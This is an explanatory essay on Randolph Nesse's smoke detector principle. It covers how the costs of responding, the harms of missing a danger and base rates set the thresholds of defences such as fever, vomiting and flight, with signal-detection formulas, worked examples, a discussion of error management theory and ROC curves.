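# The smoke detector principle and the setting of thresholds for defensive responses

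## What the smoke detector principle says

The smoke detector principle is an argument about how easily the body's protective responses should go off. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine (the study of why natural selection has left bodies open to disease), developed it over the 1980s and 1990s. If a response does little harm, the danger it protects against could do great harm, and the signs of that danger are unreliable, then the best possible system will react to weak signs, often when no danger is there. A body that is working perfectly can therefore produce many false alarms, some of them very unpleasant.

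Here, a *defence* is a protective response that burdens the body and stays off until a cue of danger triggers it. Fever, cough, vomiting, pain, inflammation, panic and flight are all defences. Skin also protects the body, but it doesn't count because it is always present and needs no trigger.

### The puzzle

Physicians routinely suppress coughs, fevers, pain and anxiety, usually without harming their patients. On his website, Nesse recalls concluding from this that the body seems to regulate these responses in a way that makes life far worse than it needs to be. In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022), he writes that, given how common anxiety and depression are, it once seemed to him that whoever designed the organism must have been incompetent or malevolent.

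Having no defences at all is disastrous, though. Nesse notes in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) that people born without the capacity for pain die in early adulthood. Nesse and Schulkin explain in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (2019) that damage builds up in these people's skin and joints, partly because they never feel the discomfort that makes everyone else shift position. The capacity for pain is therefore vital, even though most instances of pain seem unnecessary.

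Nesse's answer takes its name from the household smoke detector. A detector near a kitchen goes off when someone burns toast. People put up with this because a less sensitive detector might miss the start of a fire, and a hundred false alarms do less harm than losing a house to fire.

His animal example is an impala that hears a noise from behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. Running when there is no lion wastes some energy and grazing time, but staying when there is one may be fatal. An impala that waited until it was sure would run unnecessarily less often, but a lion would eventually catch it. The impala can respond well without calculating probabilities, as long as its nervous system reacts more readily to the kinds of noise that lions tend to make.

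If most firings of a defence are false alarms, a drug that blocks the defence will usually block a false alarm, and the patient will be fine. Nesse and Schulkin offer this as only part of the explanation for why blocking is safe, and it can't be all of it. Defences also overlap, so another may protect the patient when a drug blocks one. Blocking would also be safe if the defence's threshold really were too low, so its safety is consistent with the principle but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

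### Three conditions

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), a short reference entry, treats the principle as a special case of a more general theory of detection. In this case, responding does little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does a lot of harm, and it is uncertain whether the danger is present. The argument weakens if any of these conditions does not hold.

The assumption that false alarms do little harm is the easiest to take for granted. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Randy Nesse on why evolution left us so vulnerable to depression*, Nesse gives the example of a radar operator who has to decide whether blips coming over the North Pole are Soviet missiles or geese. A false alarm could end the world, so the operator should want overwhelming evidence before calling the blips missiles. The same theory of detection supports setting a smoke detector the opposite way, so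 that it goes off on weak evidence.

If missing a threat would instead do little harm, an animal that dropped its meal at every hint of one would go hungry for nothing. False alarms also disappear if the cue is reliable, even when responding takes little effort. If lions made a sound that nothing else made, impalas would run from that sound and ignore all others. Real cues are less reliable than that, so some false alarms are necessary for safety, but a better detector can prevent others. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, mentioned that his smoke alarm went off every couple of days and that he was content to leave it that way, Nesse told him to buy a new one, because newer alarms are better at distinguishing fires from cooking.

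Wiblin also objected that the argument seemed too powerful, because if missing one lion is fatal, everybody should be terrified all the time. Nesse replied that anxiety has benefits but also stops people from doing useful things. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, had made the same point with a grazing deer. A deer that lifts its head every few seconds to look for predators has less time to eat, mate and care for its young, while one that seldom looks up eats well until a predator kills it. "Cheap" in the principle therefore always means small relative to the harm. Nesse supposes that a bout of vomiting uses up about 500 kilocalories, which is a substantial meal and a small loss only when compared with a lethal dose of poison.

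The response must also work, a requirement that short statements of the principle tend to leave out. In his fuller versions, Nesse counts only the harm that a response would prevent, so a sprint that never outruns a lion is worth nothing, however little energy it takes.

### The four outcomes

On any occasion the danger is either present or absent, and the animal either responds or doesn't. That gives four outcomes. Write C for the cost of responding and H for the harm that follows if the danger is present and the animal does nothing. For a response that protects completely, the costs are these:

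| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| No response | Miss: costs H | Correct rejection: costs nothing |

C appears in both cells of the upper row because running takes the same effort whether or not there is a lion. It covers more than the energy spent. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), which applies the same scheme to animals that flee and call at the same time, also counts the foraging that a fleeing animal gives up. Strictly, C and H are both changes in an animal's lifetime reproductive success, and most examples use calories as a stand-in. Nesse's own notation varies, with CD standing for the cost of the *defence* in 2005 and the cost of the *danger* in the 2018 entry.

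The animal never knows which column of the table it is in, so it has to rely on a cue, which is whatever it can perceive at that moment, such as the loudness of a noise or the concentration of a toxin in the stomach. Its *threshold* is the cue strength above which it responds. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the opposite. As long as some harmless noises are as loud as some lions, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and the best one depends on how harmful each kind is.

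It also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all such cues, strong or weak, that come from real danger. The same rustle is a better reason to run at a waterhole where lions drink every evening than at one they seldom visit. Combining the base rate with the strength of the cue gives the probability that danger is present, and a fully protective response is worth making whenever that probability is greater than C divided by H. In the 2018 entry, C is 100 calories for fleeing and H is 10,000 calories for a lion attack, so the threshold is a 1% chance of a lion. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99% of flights are false alarms.

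Onlookers often can't judge a base rate well. Schneier (2009), in *Fear and Overreaction*, an essay on security, remarked that the birds at his feeder fled at the slightest movement, although he had never seen a predator take a bird there. Several readers replied that they had seen such an attack, and one reported that hawks took a bird from his mother's feeders about every three days. These are all anecdotes, but they show how easily a well-set defence can seem excessive to someone who hasn't seen an attack.

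### How the argument developed

Signal detection theory predates its use in medicine. Engineers needed a way to decide whether a click on a wire was a message or noise, and David Green and John Swets gave the standard account for the study of perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). They treat a detector's ability to tell signal from noise separately from the amount of evidence it requires before it responds. Nearly all of Nesse's argument depends on this distinction. A detector that often gives false alarms may be bad at telling signal from noise, or it may be good at it but have a low threshold.

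Nesse was circulating a draft of his ideas by 1982. Marks and Nesse credit a 1990 paper of his with the point that repeated false alarms may do less harm than a single failure to respond to a great danger. Nesse himself traces the first clear statement of the principle to the chapter on defences in *Why We Get Sick* (1994), which he wrote with the evolutionary biologist George Williams. A paper in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences* followed in 2001, with the principle as its title. The 2005 paper analysed the principle using signal detection theory and extended it to responses that vary in strength. The short entry came out online in December 2018 but belongs to the journal's 2019 volume, so some people cite it as 2019. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed a closely related theory, error management theory, in 2000 to explain apparent errors in human judgement.

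Nesse claims little originality for the logic. He calls the principle a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because doing so risks little and could avoid an infinite loss. The size of the effect surprised him, and he has said more than once that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

### The assumption that selection gets it about right

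So far the argument describes an ideal system. It applies to real fevers and panic only if natural selection has brought the body's thresholds near the ideal. In the 2005 paper, Nesse openly adopts this as a working assumption. Biologists who study behaviour call it the "phenotypic gambit". They treat a behavioural tendency as though selection had shaped it directly, and leave aside the genes and mechanisms that produce it. Physiologists have long assumed much the same about the body's internal regulation, and Nesse thinks the assumption has been useful in both fields.

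Nesse himself gives most of the reasons to be cautious about the principle. His 2022 chapter notes that natural selection is limited by chance, cannot start a bad design afresh, and works slowly when environments change. People also differ enormously in how easily they become anxious, from far too easily to not nearly easily enough. The differences should be smaller if one threshold were clearly best and selection had enforced it. Nesse suggests that a fairly wide range of thresholds may have served our ancestors about equally well, or that the level of danger varied a good deal from place to place. Either explanation is compatible with the principle as a rough tendency, but gives little support to the idea that a given person's threshold is close to the best one.

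To calculate where a threshold should lie, one needs to know how cue strength is distributed when danger is present and when it is absent. For the impala, that means the loudness of the noises lions make near bushes and the loudness of everything else. In 2005 Nesse reported that he had been unable to find such distributions for any biological defence. He invented the numbers in his examples to illustrate the reasoning, and they vary between publications. The loss from an attack is 1,000 times the loss from fleeing in the 2005 paper, 100 times in the 2018 entry, and 1,000 times again in the 2022 chapter.

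Nesse did not have these distributions, so he argued indirectly. Our defences are not constantly triggered, so danger and noise must usually be distinguishable. But many people feel anxious when nothing threatens them, so for some dangers the cues may overlap a great deal. He added that some defences, including anxiety, must do little harm compared with the harms they prevent. This last step is the weak one, because it infers how harmful anxiety is from how often it occurs. That inference is legitimate only if the threshold is already near its optimum, which is what is in question. If selection had left the threshold badly set, we could see the same frequent anxiety. Schneier quotes Nesse as saying that the overresponsiveness of many defences "is an illusion", but for any particular defence that is still a hypothesis.

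Some of the missing measurements could be made. Nesse proposed recording how much fever results from increasing doses of endotoxin (a bacterial product that provokes fever), or how much vomiting results from increasing doses of a gut toxin, and he suspected that drug companies already had relevant results from their screening trials. H is harder to measure because the cost of not fleeing depends on how many predators are nearby, how exposed the animal is and how fast it can run. Data for human anxiety were still missing in 2022, when Nesse wrote that the optimal level was hard to determine without data linking people's anxiety to their reproductive success in ancestral environments.

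### Explaining a threshold and choosing one

People use the principle both to explain why an evolved defence fires as often as it does and to decide where a threshold ought to be, as a physician does when prescribing a cough suppressant or an engineer does when designing an alarm. Nesse does both, sometimes in the same passage. *Nesse's Laws for deciding when it is safe to use drugs* (Nesse, 2004) begins with what an optimal evolved mechanism will do and then applies this to prescribing, arguing that blocking unnecessary responses relieves a great deal of suffering, provided that someone can anticipate when the response is essential.

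The explanation and the decision use the same comparison, but with different quantities. In the explanation, C and H are effects on reproduction, averaged over the environments in which the defence evolved. In the decision, they are whatever the person deciding has reason to care about now. A panic attack may have very little effect on reproduction and still be among the worst half-hours of someone's life. That misery affects selection only through reproduction, but a physician should give it weight in its own right. A threshold can therefore be exactly what selection would favour and still be too low for the person who has it.

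The threshold can also be too high. Nesse thinks that people have far too little fear of guns, driving and electrical wires, because these dangers are too recent for natural selection to have adjusted our responses to them. In his 2005 paper, he warns physicians against the "clinician's illusion" of mistaking the defence for the disease, and against the opposite mistake of assuming that defences are always useful.

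The smoke detector principle does not always favour caution when applied to present-day costs. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse estimates that the chance of a fire engine needing a given hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access, and that these towns would be safer if they installed parking meters beside the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

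## Setting the threshold for an all-or-none response

Vomiting and panic either happen or they don't. Nesse uses them as his basic cases because each does roughly the same harm every time, so to regulate them well the body only has to set the right threshold for starting them.

### From costs to a probability

Take the impala again. It has heard a noise, and given what the noise was like, there is some probability, q, that a lion made it. Running costs C either way, while staying costs H only if there is a lion, or qH on average. Running is the cheaper choice when C is less than qH, which means when

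q > C/H

In Nesse's 2018 example, that was 100 calories divided by 10,000, or 1%.

The rule so far assumes that running always works. Suppose instead that it averts only a fraction e of the harm. An impala that runs now pays C plus the part of the harm that running fails to avert, (1−e)qH, and one that stays still pays qH. Running is cheaper when

q > C/(eH)

With the same calorie figures, the threshold rises from 1% to 2% if flight prevents half the loss, and to 10% if it prevents a tenth. If flight prevents only a hundredth of the loss, the impala uses 100 calories to save 100 even when it is certain a lion is there, so running is never worthwhile.

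Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gives a more general version for dangers that can do several kinds of harm. A lion might kill the impala, wound it or give up the chase. The expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, and the animal should respond if doing so reduces that sum by more than C. The harm figure in Nesse's 2005 paper already includes only the harm that the response prevents, so dividing by e would set the threshold too high.

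### From a probability to a cue

The impala hears only how loud the noise is, so its threshold has to be a loudness and not a value of q.

Bayes' rule links the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Before the impala considers how loud the noise is, the odds of a lion are p/(1−p), where p is the base rate. The loudness then multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a noise that loud if a lion made it, divided by the probability if something harmless did. If a noise that loud is three times as probable from a lion as from something harmless, the odds triple.

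The bar of C/H is a probability. As odds, it is C/(H−C). The impala should run when the odds after hearing the noise are greater than that, and rearranging gives

likelihood ratio > [(1−p)/p] × [C/(H−C)]

For a response that gives only partial protection, replace H with eH.

The expression (1−p)/p is the number of harmless cues for every dangerous one. If there are nine, the evidence has to be nine times stronger than it would if the two were equally common. People often leave this part out. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, imagine an airport guard who knows that 99% of terrorists, but only 20% of other travellers, dress in a certain way. The likelihood ratio is about 5, so a guard who looks only at that ratio stops everyone dressed like this. Yet even if one traveller in ten were a terrorist, which is far too high a figure, someone dressed this way would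 probably be harmless. A guard who took account of this and tried only to be right as often as possible would stop nobody. That guard would make far fewer mistakes but would be useless, because both guards ignore how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The threshold depends on H and C through the ratio C/(H−C). If there is no lion, running wastes C. If there is one, running saves H but still uses up C, so the net saving is H−C. A larger H lowers the threshold and a larger C raises it. When H is a thousand times C, dividing by H instead of H−C barely changes the result, but the difference is noticeable when H and C are closer in size.

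In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) give the full formula, which they take from Green and Swets. It assigns a separate value to each of the four outcomes. The part of the formula that depends on these values is the advantage of a correct rejection over a false alarm, divided by the advantage of a hit over a miss. This version is useful if, for example, a hit also teaches the animal where lions hide.

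Haselton and Nettle's example is a person who sees something long and thin in the grass, where there are nine sticks for every snake. Stepping away from a stick is a loss of 1 unit. If missing a snake is also a loss of 1, stepping away is worthwhile only when the object's appearance is at least nine times as typical of snakes as of sticks, so the best policy leans towards assuming a stick. If missing a snake is a loss of 50, the required ratio drops to 0.18, and the person should step away even when the object's appearance is over five times as typical of sticks as of snakes. Because sticks were nine times as common to begin with, the odds at that threshold are 50 to 1 that the object is a stick. Haselton and Nettle understate this when they describe a stick as over five times more likely given the evidence.

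### Where the threshold falls

To turn the required ratio into a loudness, one needs to know how loud lions and harmless animals usually are. The textbook assumption is that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Measure loudness in standard deviations and put the average harmless noise at zero. The average lion is then at d′, the *discriminability*, which is the distance between the two averages. Under these assumptions the likelihood ratio at loudness x is e^(d′x − d′²/2), where e is for once the base of natural logarithms and not the fraction of harm averted. Setting this equal to the required ratio and taking logarithms gives the criterion:

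x = ln(ratio)/d′ + d′/2

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the two averages, where the curves cross and a noise is equally typical of lions and of harmless animals. The other term moves the threshold away from that midpoint. When the required ratio is below 1, this term is negative, so the threshold is quieter than the midpoint.

Because d′ divides the logarithm, costs and base rates move the threshold furthest from the midpoint when the detector is poor. If lions and harmless animals sounded nearly alike, the impala would gain little by listening. It would do best to run from almost every sound if pH is greater than C, and from almost none if pH is less than C.

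A single threshold also depends on the two curves having the same spread. If lions varied more in loudness than harmless animals did, an unusually quiet noise could also indicate a lion, and the best policy would be to run from very loud and very quiet noises but not from those in between. Anyone with real measurements should compare the spreads before using the formula.

### Nesse's ten-to-one example, recalculated

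In his 2005 paper, Nesse works through a case in which danger and noise are equally common, H is ten times C, and d′ is 2. He gives the required likelihood ratio as 1/11, which puts the threshold at −0.2. The animal then responds to 98.6% of dangers and 57.9% of harmless cues.

The 1/11 is a mistake that comes from adding C to H instead of subtracting it, as though a hit brought a benefit of C rather than a cost. In Nesse's cost table a hit costs C, so the ratio should be 1/(10−1), or 1/9. The logarithm of 1/9 is −2.197. Dividing by 2 and adding 1 gives a criterion of about −0.10, at which the animal responds to 98.2% of dangers and 53.9% of harmless cues. Haselton and Nettle seem to have made the same mistake. When a miss costs 10 in their snake example, they give a threshold of 0.82, which is nine times 1/11, but the payoffs they state give 0.9.

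Nesse's conclusion still holds. The best threshold is below the average harmless cue, and the animal reacts to more than half of all harmless cues. An animal using his threshold instead of the correct one would lose only about 0.2% more on average.

An animal that tries to make as few mistakes as possible would put its threshold at the midpoint, 1. It would be wrong about 16% of the time, whereas the animal at −0.10 is wrong about 28% of the time. But the more accurate animal loses an average of 1.29C per cue, while the other loses 0.85C. The more accurate animal would even do better to run from every cue, for a loss of exactly C each time.

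A better detector helps more than any adjustment of the threshold. If d′ rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the best criterion moves up to 1.45, hits rise to 99.5% and the false-alarm rate falls to 7.3%. Leaving the threshold at its old value would lose most of this benefit. The 2005 paper makes a second error on this point. In a later example, Nesse writes that the criterion and the false-alarm rate stay the same when d′ goes from 2 to 4, but the percentages he gives are right only if the criterion rises by more than two standard deviations.

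### When the inputs are only roughly known

When C, H and p are uncertain, the practical course is to change each of them by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, and see how far the threshold moves. Here is the ten-to-one example with tenfold changes:

| Change | Ratio required | Criterion | Hits | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | −0.10 | 98.2% | 53.9% |
| H ten times larger, or C ten times smaller | 1/99 | −1.30 | 99.95% | 90.3% |
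| H ten times smaller, or C ten times larger | No ratio is high enough | Never respond | 0% | 0% |
| p falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 19/9 | 1.37 | 73.4% | 8.5% |

The third row is correct, though it looks odd. If H is only as large as C, responding does as much harm as it prevents, so no evidence can justify it. When H is only slightly larger than C, small errors in estimating either one matter a great deal. When H is much larger, a tenfold change in H/C, or in the odds of danger, moves the criterion by about 2.3/d′ standard deviations, which is 1.15 when d′ is 2 and half that when d′ is 4. Not knowing whether H is a thousand or ten thousand times C therefore matters less than it might seem, particularly with a good detector.

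In the last row, danger has become rare, and a miss is still only ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The best threshold now lies above the midpoint, and an animal using it ignores about a quarter of real dangers. "Better safe than sorry" is poor advice here, despite the greater harm from a miss.

Underestimating the odds of danger when setting the threshold can be much worse than overestimating them, most of all when the danger is very improbable and very harmful. If danger accounts for half of all cues, overestimating the odds tenfold raises the average loss by about 12%, while underestimating them tenfold raises it by about 58%. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a blog post that models a building's sprinkler system, has a similar result for 20-fold errors, also with a d′ of 2.

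That is good guidance for fires, but it doesn't hold everywhere. When danger accounts for only 5% of cues and H is 10C, overestimating the odds of danger tenfold raises the average cost by 83%, while underestimating them tenfold raises it by 48%. For bell curves of equal spread, the best threshold is below the midpoint if pH is greater than C, and setting it too low is then the safer error. If pH is less than C, the best threshold is above the midpoint, and setting it too high is safer.

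A person setting a threshold might calculate the criterion at both ends of the plausible range of inputs and compare the misses and false alarms each would produce. If the errors are tolerable at both ends, more precise estimates aren't worth the trouble. Otherwise, it makes sense to measure the input that moves the criterion most. Nesse makes one such check in an example where H is a thousand times C, and finds that the criterion rises by 1.1 standard deviations when the share of cues that accompany danger falls from a half to a tenth.

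### Biased action and biased belief

In the ten-to-one example, the probability of danger at the threshold is 10%. An animal at that point can be 90% sure that there is no lion and still run, because of the harm a lion could do. The rule biases the animal toward running without changing its estimate of the danger.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, seem to go further. They start from the same engineering logic, with a fire alarm as one of their examples, and argue that selection has biased human judgement in the same way. In courtship, they reasoned, an ancestral man who failed to notice a woman's interest lost a chance to reproduce, while one who imagined interest only wasted some effort. Men should therefore overestimate women's interest. A woman who wrongly believed a man was committed might have had to raise a child alone, so women should underestimate men's commitment.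 They also predicted that men would judge their own sisters accurately.

In their first study, 217 students answered on seven-point scales. Women agreed more strongly than men did that men avoid commitment (4.52 against 3.96). Men saw more sexual interest than women did in women's behaviour, such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39). But men also gave higher ratings to men's behaviour, so this result fits equally well with men seeing more sexual interest in both sexes. Haselton and Buss acknowledged that their questions about commitment may have been leading, since all of them concerned avoiding it. They found the commitment effect again in a second study of 289 people, designed to avoid that problem.

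Haselton and Nettle extended the theory to many other judgements. For instance, people judge an approaching sound to be closer than a receding one at the same distance, which gives them extra time to prepare. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true".

McKay and Efferson think this definition hides the main question. They call it a behavioural bias when someone makes one kind of error more often than the other, and a cognitive bias when someone's beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. A behavioural bias doesn't require a cognitive one. They imagine a man for whom approaching a woman is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate,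 even though he looks deluded. Similarly, a body can cough at many harmless irritations without any distortion in how it processes information, because an unnecessary cough does little harm.

McKay and Efferson argue that if error management theory is only about behaviour, it is correct but follows directly from expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The theory is new only if it is about belief, and it then needs the further premise that something prevented selection from producing accurate beliefs. Without such an obstacle, a distorted belief has no advantage. For example, someone in the path of a moving object does best to estimate its arrival time correctly and then get ready early.

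An observer can infer little about a person's beliefs from behaviour alone. If the person responds more readily, the observer can't tell whether they think the danger is more probable, think the harm would be greater, or are more confident that a miss would be the worse error in this situation.

Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest what the missing obstacle might be. Brains can't keep accurate statistics on every danger, and calculating with them would be slow and produce errors. A built-in distortion might need fewer resources or allow faster action. It might also evolve more easily from existing mechanisms, even if a better design existed that selection couldn't reach by small steps. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that any particular belief is distorted. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary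 explanations of cognitive biases*, suggest that an evolutionary theory of such biases may have to analyse how those constraints evolved.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the two ideas in an experiment with 670 subjects in Zurich. Subjects guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. It was red one time in three, and each subject saw a private hint that was right 60% of the time. Subjects guessed red 16.9% of the time when both errors cost the same, and 58.8% of the time when missing red cost twice as much as missing blue. The threshold rule predicts such a jump. Subjects who relied only on their own hints and followed the rule exactly would never have guessed red when the costs were equal. When missing red cost twice as much, they would have guessed red whenever the hint was red,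 about 47% of the time.

In some sessions the instructions also described the gains and losses under red as rewards and punishments from an unseen "we". The researchers hoped this would activate an evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents, but it had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against biased beliefs, since the change of wording may not have been enough to activate the tendency. The effect of the costs is much stronger evidence that people can shift their choices substantially without biased beliefs.

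The courtship findings have also become less secure. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban, in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, point out that researchers can't measure women's intentions directly, so women may be understating their interest while men judge it about right. In a speed-dating study of 1,226 people, *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest*, men did overestimate their partners' interest and women underestimated it. The difference between the sexes became negligible once the researchers controlled for attitudes to casual sex and the tendency to project one's own interest onto the other person. This doesn't refute the evolutionary account, because selection could have produced the bias through projection. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, reports two further experiments, with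 85 and 271 participants, in which Jordann Brandner and colleagues found no overestimation by men. Those participants read short written descriptions, which are much easier to interpret than a real conversation.

Even if selection distorted human beliefs, someone setting a threshold today usually does better to keep the estimate of danger accurate and put all the caution into C and H. Inflating the estimate as well counts the same caution twice. In the ten-to-one example, inflating the odds of danger tenfold before applying the rule moves the criterion to −1.25, raises the false-alarm rate from 54% to 89%, and increases the expected loss by 12%. An inflated estimate also misleads anyone who uses it for a different decision. A 10% chance of a lion may justify a short sprint but not abandoning the only waterhole for miles.

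## Counting the false alarms a threshold will produce

Nesse's best-known figures for false alarms are easy to misread. In his 2005 paper, he supposes that fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack does harm equivalent to 300,000. He concludes that 999 out of every 1,000 flights will be false alarms. In his 2018 entry, he uses a ratio of 100 to 1 and puts the share at 99%.

A threshold gives the share of false alarms only for the weakest cues that trigger a response. If an impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000, then 999 in 1,000 of the noises that only just make it run are false alarms. The share over all flights is lower, because many of the noises that make it run are louder, and louder noises come from lions more often. The impala also runs when a lion is in plain view. In the ten-to-one example, 90% of cues exactly at the threshold are harmless, but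 only 35% of all responses are false alarms.

In the 2005 paper, Nesse also gives an overall share of 37% for the ten-to-one example, which is slightly too high because his threshold is slightly too low. For three examples in which H is 1,000 times C, he gives 50%, 89% and 65%. He doesn't remark on how far these are below 99.9%.

To get the overall share, start with the number of false alarms for each hit:

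false alarms per hit = [(1−p)/p] × (false-alarm rate / hit rate)

The share of responses that are false alarms has two upper limits. Any useful detector responds to a larger fraction of dangers than of harmless cues, so the share can't be higher than 1−p, the proportion of cues that are harmless. If the threshold is optimal, every response is to a cue with at least a C/H chance of danger, so the share also can't be higher than 1−C/H. Nesse's 99.9% is this second limit.

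Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, writes that when defences use few resources, false alarms will "vastly outnumber responses to real danger". This holds only if dangerous cues are also much rarer than harmless ones. If half of all cues come from lions, false alarms can't outnumber hits, however little effort running away takes.

### Four cases with the same costs

In all four cases below, H is 1,000 times C and the threshold is the best one, calculated with the criterion formula for two bell curves of equal spread. The first three cases come from Nesse.

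| p | d′ | Criterion | Dangers missed | False-alarm rate | False-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2.45 | 0.0004% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 | −1.35 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 99.5% |

The impala in the top row runs from almost everything, yet half its flights are from real lions. The impala in the bottom row ignores 84% of harmless noises, yet 99.5% of its flights are false alarms. Lions make 100 of every 100,000 noises, and this second impala runs from 84 of those and from about 15,850 of the harmless ones. Lowering its threshold to catch more of the 16 lions it misses would be a mistake, because each extra lion detected would add more than 999 wasted flights.

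The second impala's threshold is at the midpoint between the two curves, and nearly all its flights are false alarms because lions are rare. Someone who saw only the flights would mistake it for the more nervous of the two. An observer needs the false-alarm rate to tell whether an animal's threshold is low, because a high share of false alarms among its flights is not evidence of that. Measuring the rate requires counting the harmless cues the animal ignored, which are much harder to notice than flights.

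Machine detectors also produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration once considered for luggage. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, producing an estimated 5 million false alarms for each correct one. Those numbers imply about one bomb in 95 million bags. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* gives a milder example. Half of all products were faulty, and when the better of two alarms (d′ = 2.6) went off, it was right 90% of the time. If only one product in 1,000 were faulty, the same alarm with the same threshold would be right less than 1% of the time.

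If the share of alarms that are false is higher than 1−C/H in the long run, the threshold is too low, whatever the base rate. For example, when H is 100 times C, the limit is 99%, so a defence that protects completely but has 99.5% false alarms in the long run has too low a threshold.

Beauchamp (2010) writes in *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers* that false alarms make up a "surprisingly high proportion" of all alarms in birds and mammals. He expected more of them in dim light, which makes threats harder to identify, and fewer when fleeing uses more energy. Both expectations follow from the threshold rule, because dim light lowers d′ and the extra energy raises C.

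The share of alarms that are false is hard to interpret on its own. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls* reports 310 hours of observing sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey, with 86 encounters in which the observed monkey called first. In 23 of these (27%), it was calling at something that was probably no threat. Young juveniles gave 0.58 first alarms an hour, compared with 0.16 for adults, and more than half of the young juveniles' alarms were for harmless things. They may be worse at recognising predators, or they may call on weaker evidence, and the share of false alarms is compatible with either explanation.

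### What a better detector is worth

The second and third rows of the table show an example in which Nesse mistakenly says that the criterion and the false-alarm rate stay the same when d′ rises from 2 to 4. He concludes that the better detector "improves things only a little", but the false-alarm rate falls from about 91% to 21%.

Among the 900 harmless cues in every 1,000, the better detector reduces false alarms from 821 to 185. The average loss per cue drops from 0.96C to 0.36C. An animal that ran from every cue would lose exactly C each time, so given these losses the poorer detector is barely better than having none, while the better one removes most of the avoidable loss. Nesse may have underrated the improvement because he looked at the share of alarms that were false, which falls only from 89% to 65%.

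Misses rise slightly, from 0.04% to 0.07%, because a few more are now worth accepting to avoid many false alarms. An animal that kept misses at 0.04% could still cut its false-alarm rate to 26%. Nesse's 2018 entry correctly states that better information can reduce false alarms without compromising safety.

### The menu of error pairs

A *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, shows every combination of errors a given detector can produce. The graph plots the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, and each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector never responds, to the top right, where it responds to everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, but only better information can move the curve itself towards the top left corner, where there are no errors.

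Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. Suppose that recalling every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer catches 80% of cancers and recalls 20% of healthy women, and that lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95% but recalls 50%. Swets and colleagues leave readers to judge by eye whether these two points lie on the same curve. Under the bell-curve assumptions they very nearly do, because d′ is 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second. The 2% threshold therefore distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women about as well as the 5% threshold, but it catches another 15 in every 100 cancers and recalls another 30 in every 100 healthy women.

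That exchange of 15 for 30 gives the curve an average slope of one half between the two points. The lower threshold is better if the likelihood ratio required, given the base rate and the harms of each error, is below one half. If one woman in 200 has cancer, a missed cancer must do at least 400 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall for the lower threshold to be better.

The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the required ratio. Swets and colleagues report that thresholds in practice usually fall where the slope is between 5 and 1/5. The top row of the table requires a slope of 1/999, which is far into the flat part of the curve at the upper right, where the animal accepts many more false alarms for a tiny gain in hits.

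People often summarise a detector by the area under its curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The area is the probability that the detector gives the higher score to the dangerous cue when shown one dangerous cue and one harmless one. A detector with a large area can still produce many false alarms. The area is 0.92 for a d′ of 2 and 0.998 for a d′ of 4, but at the costs in the table the first detector has a false-alarm rate of 91% and the second 21%.

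A ROC graph is most useful when it separates poor detection from badly chosen thresholds. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had 121 technicians inspect them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical eddy currents. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' results covered almost the whole graph, with false-alarm rates from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy also differed greatly between bases, with the area under the ROC curve ranging from about 0.95 to about 0.55. Some bases needed to learn what a crack looked like, and the technicians as a group needed an agreed threshold.

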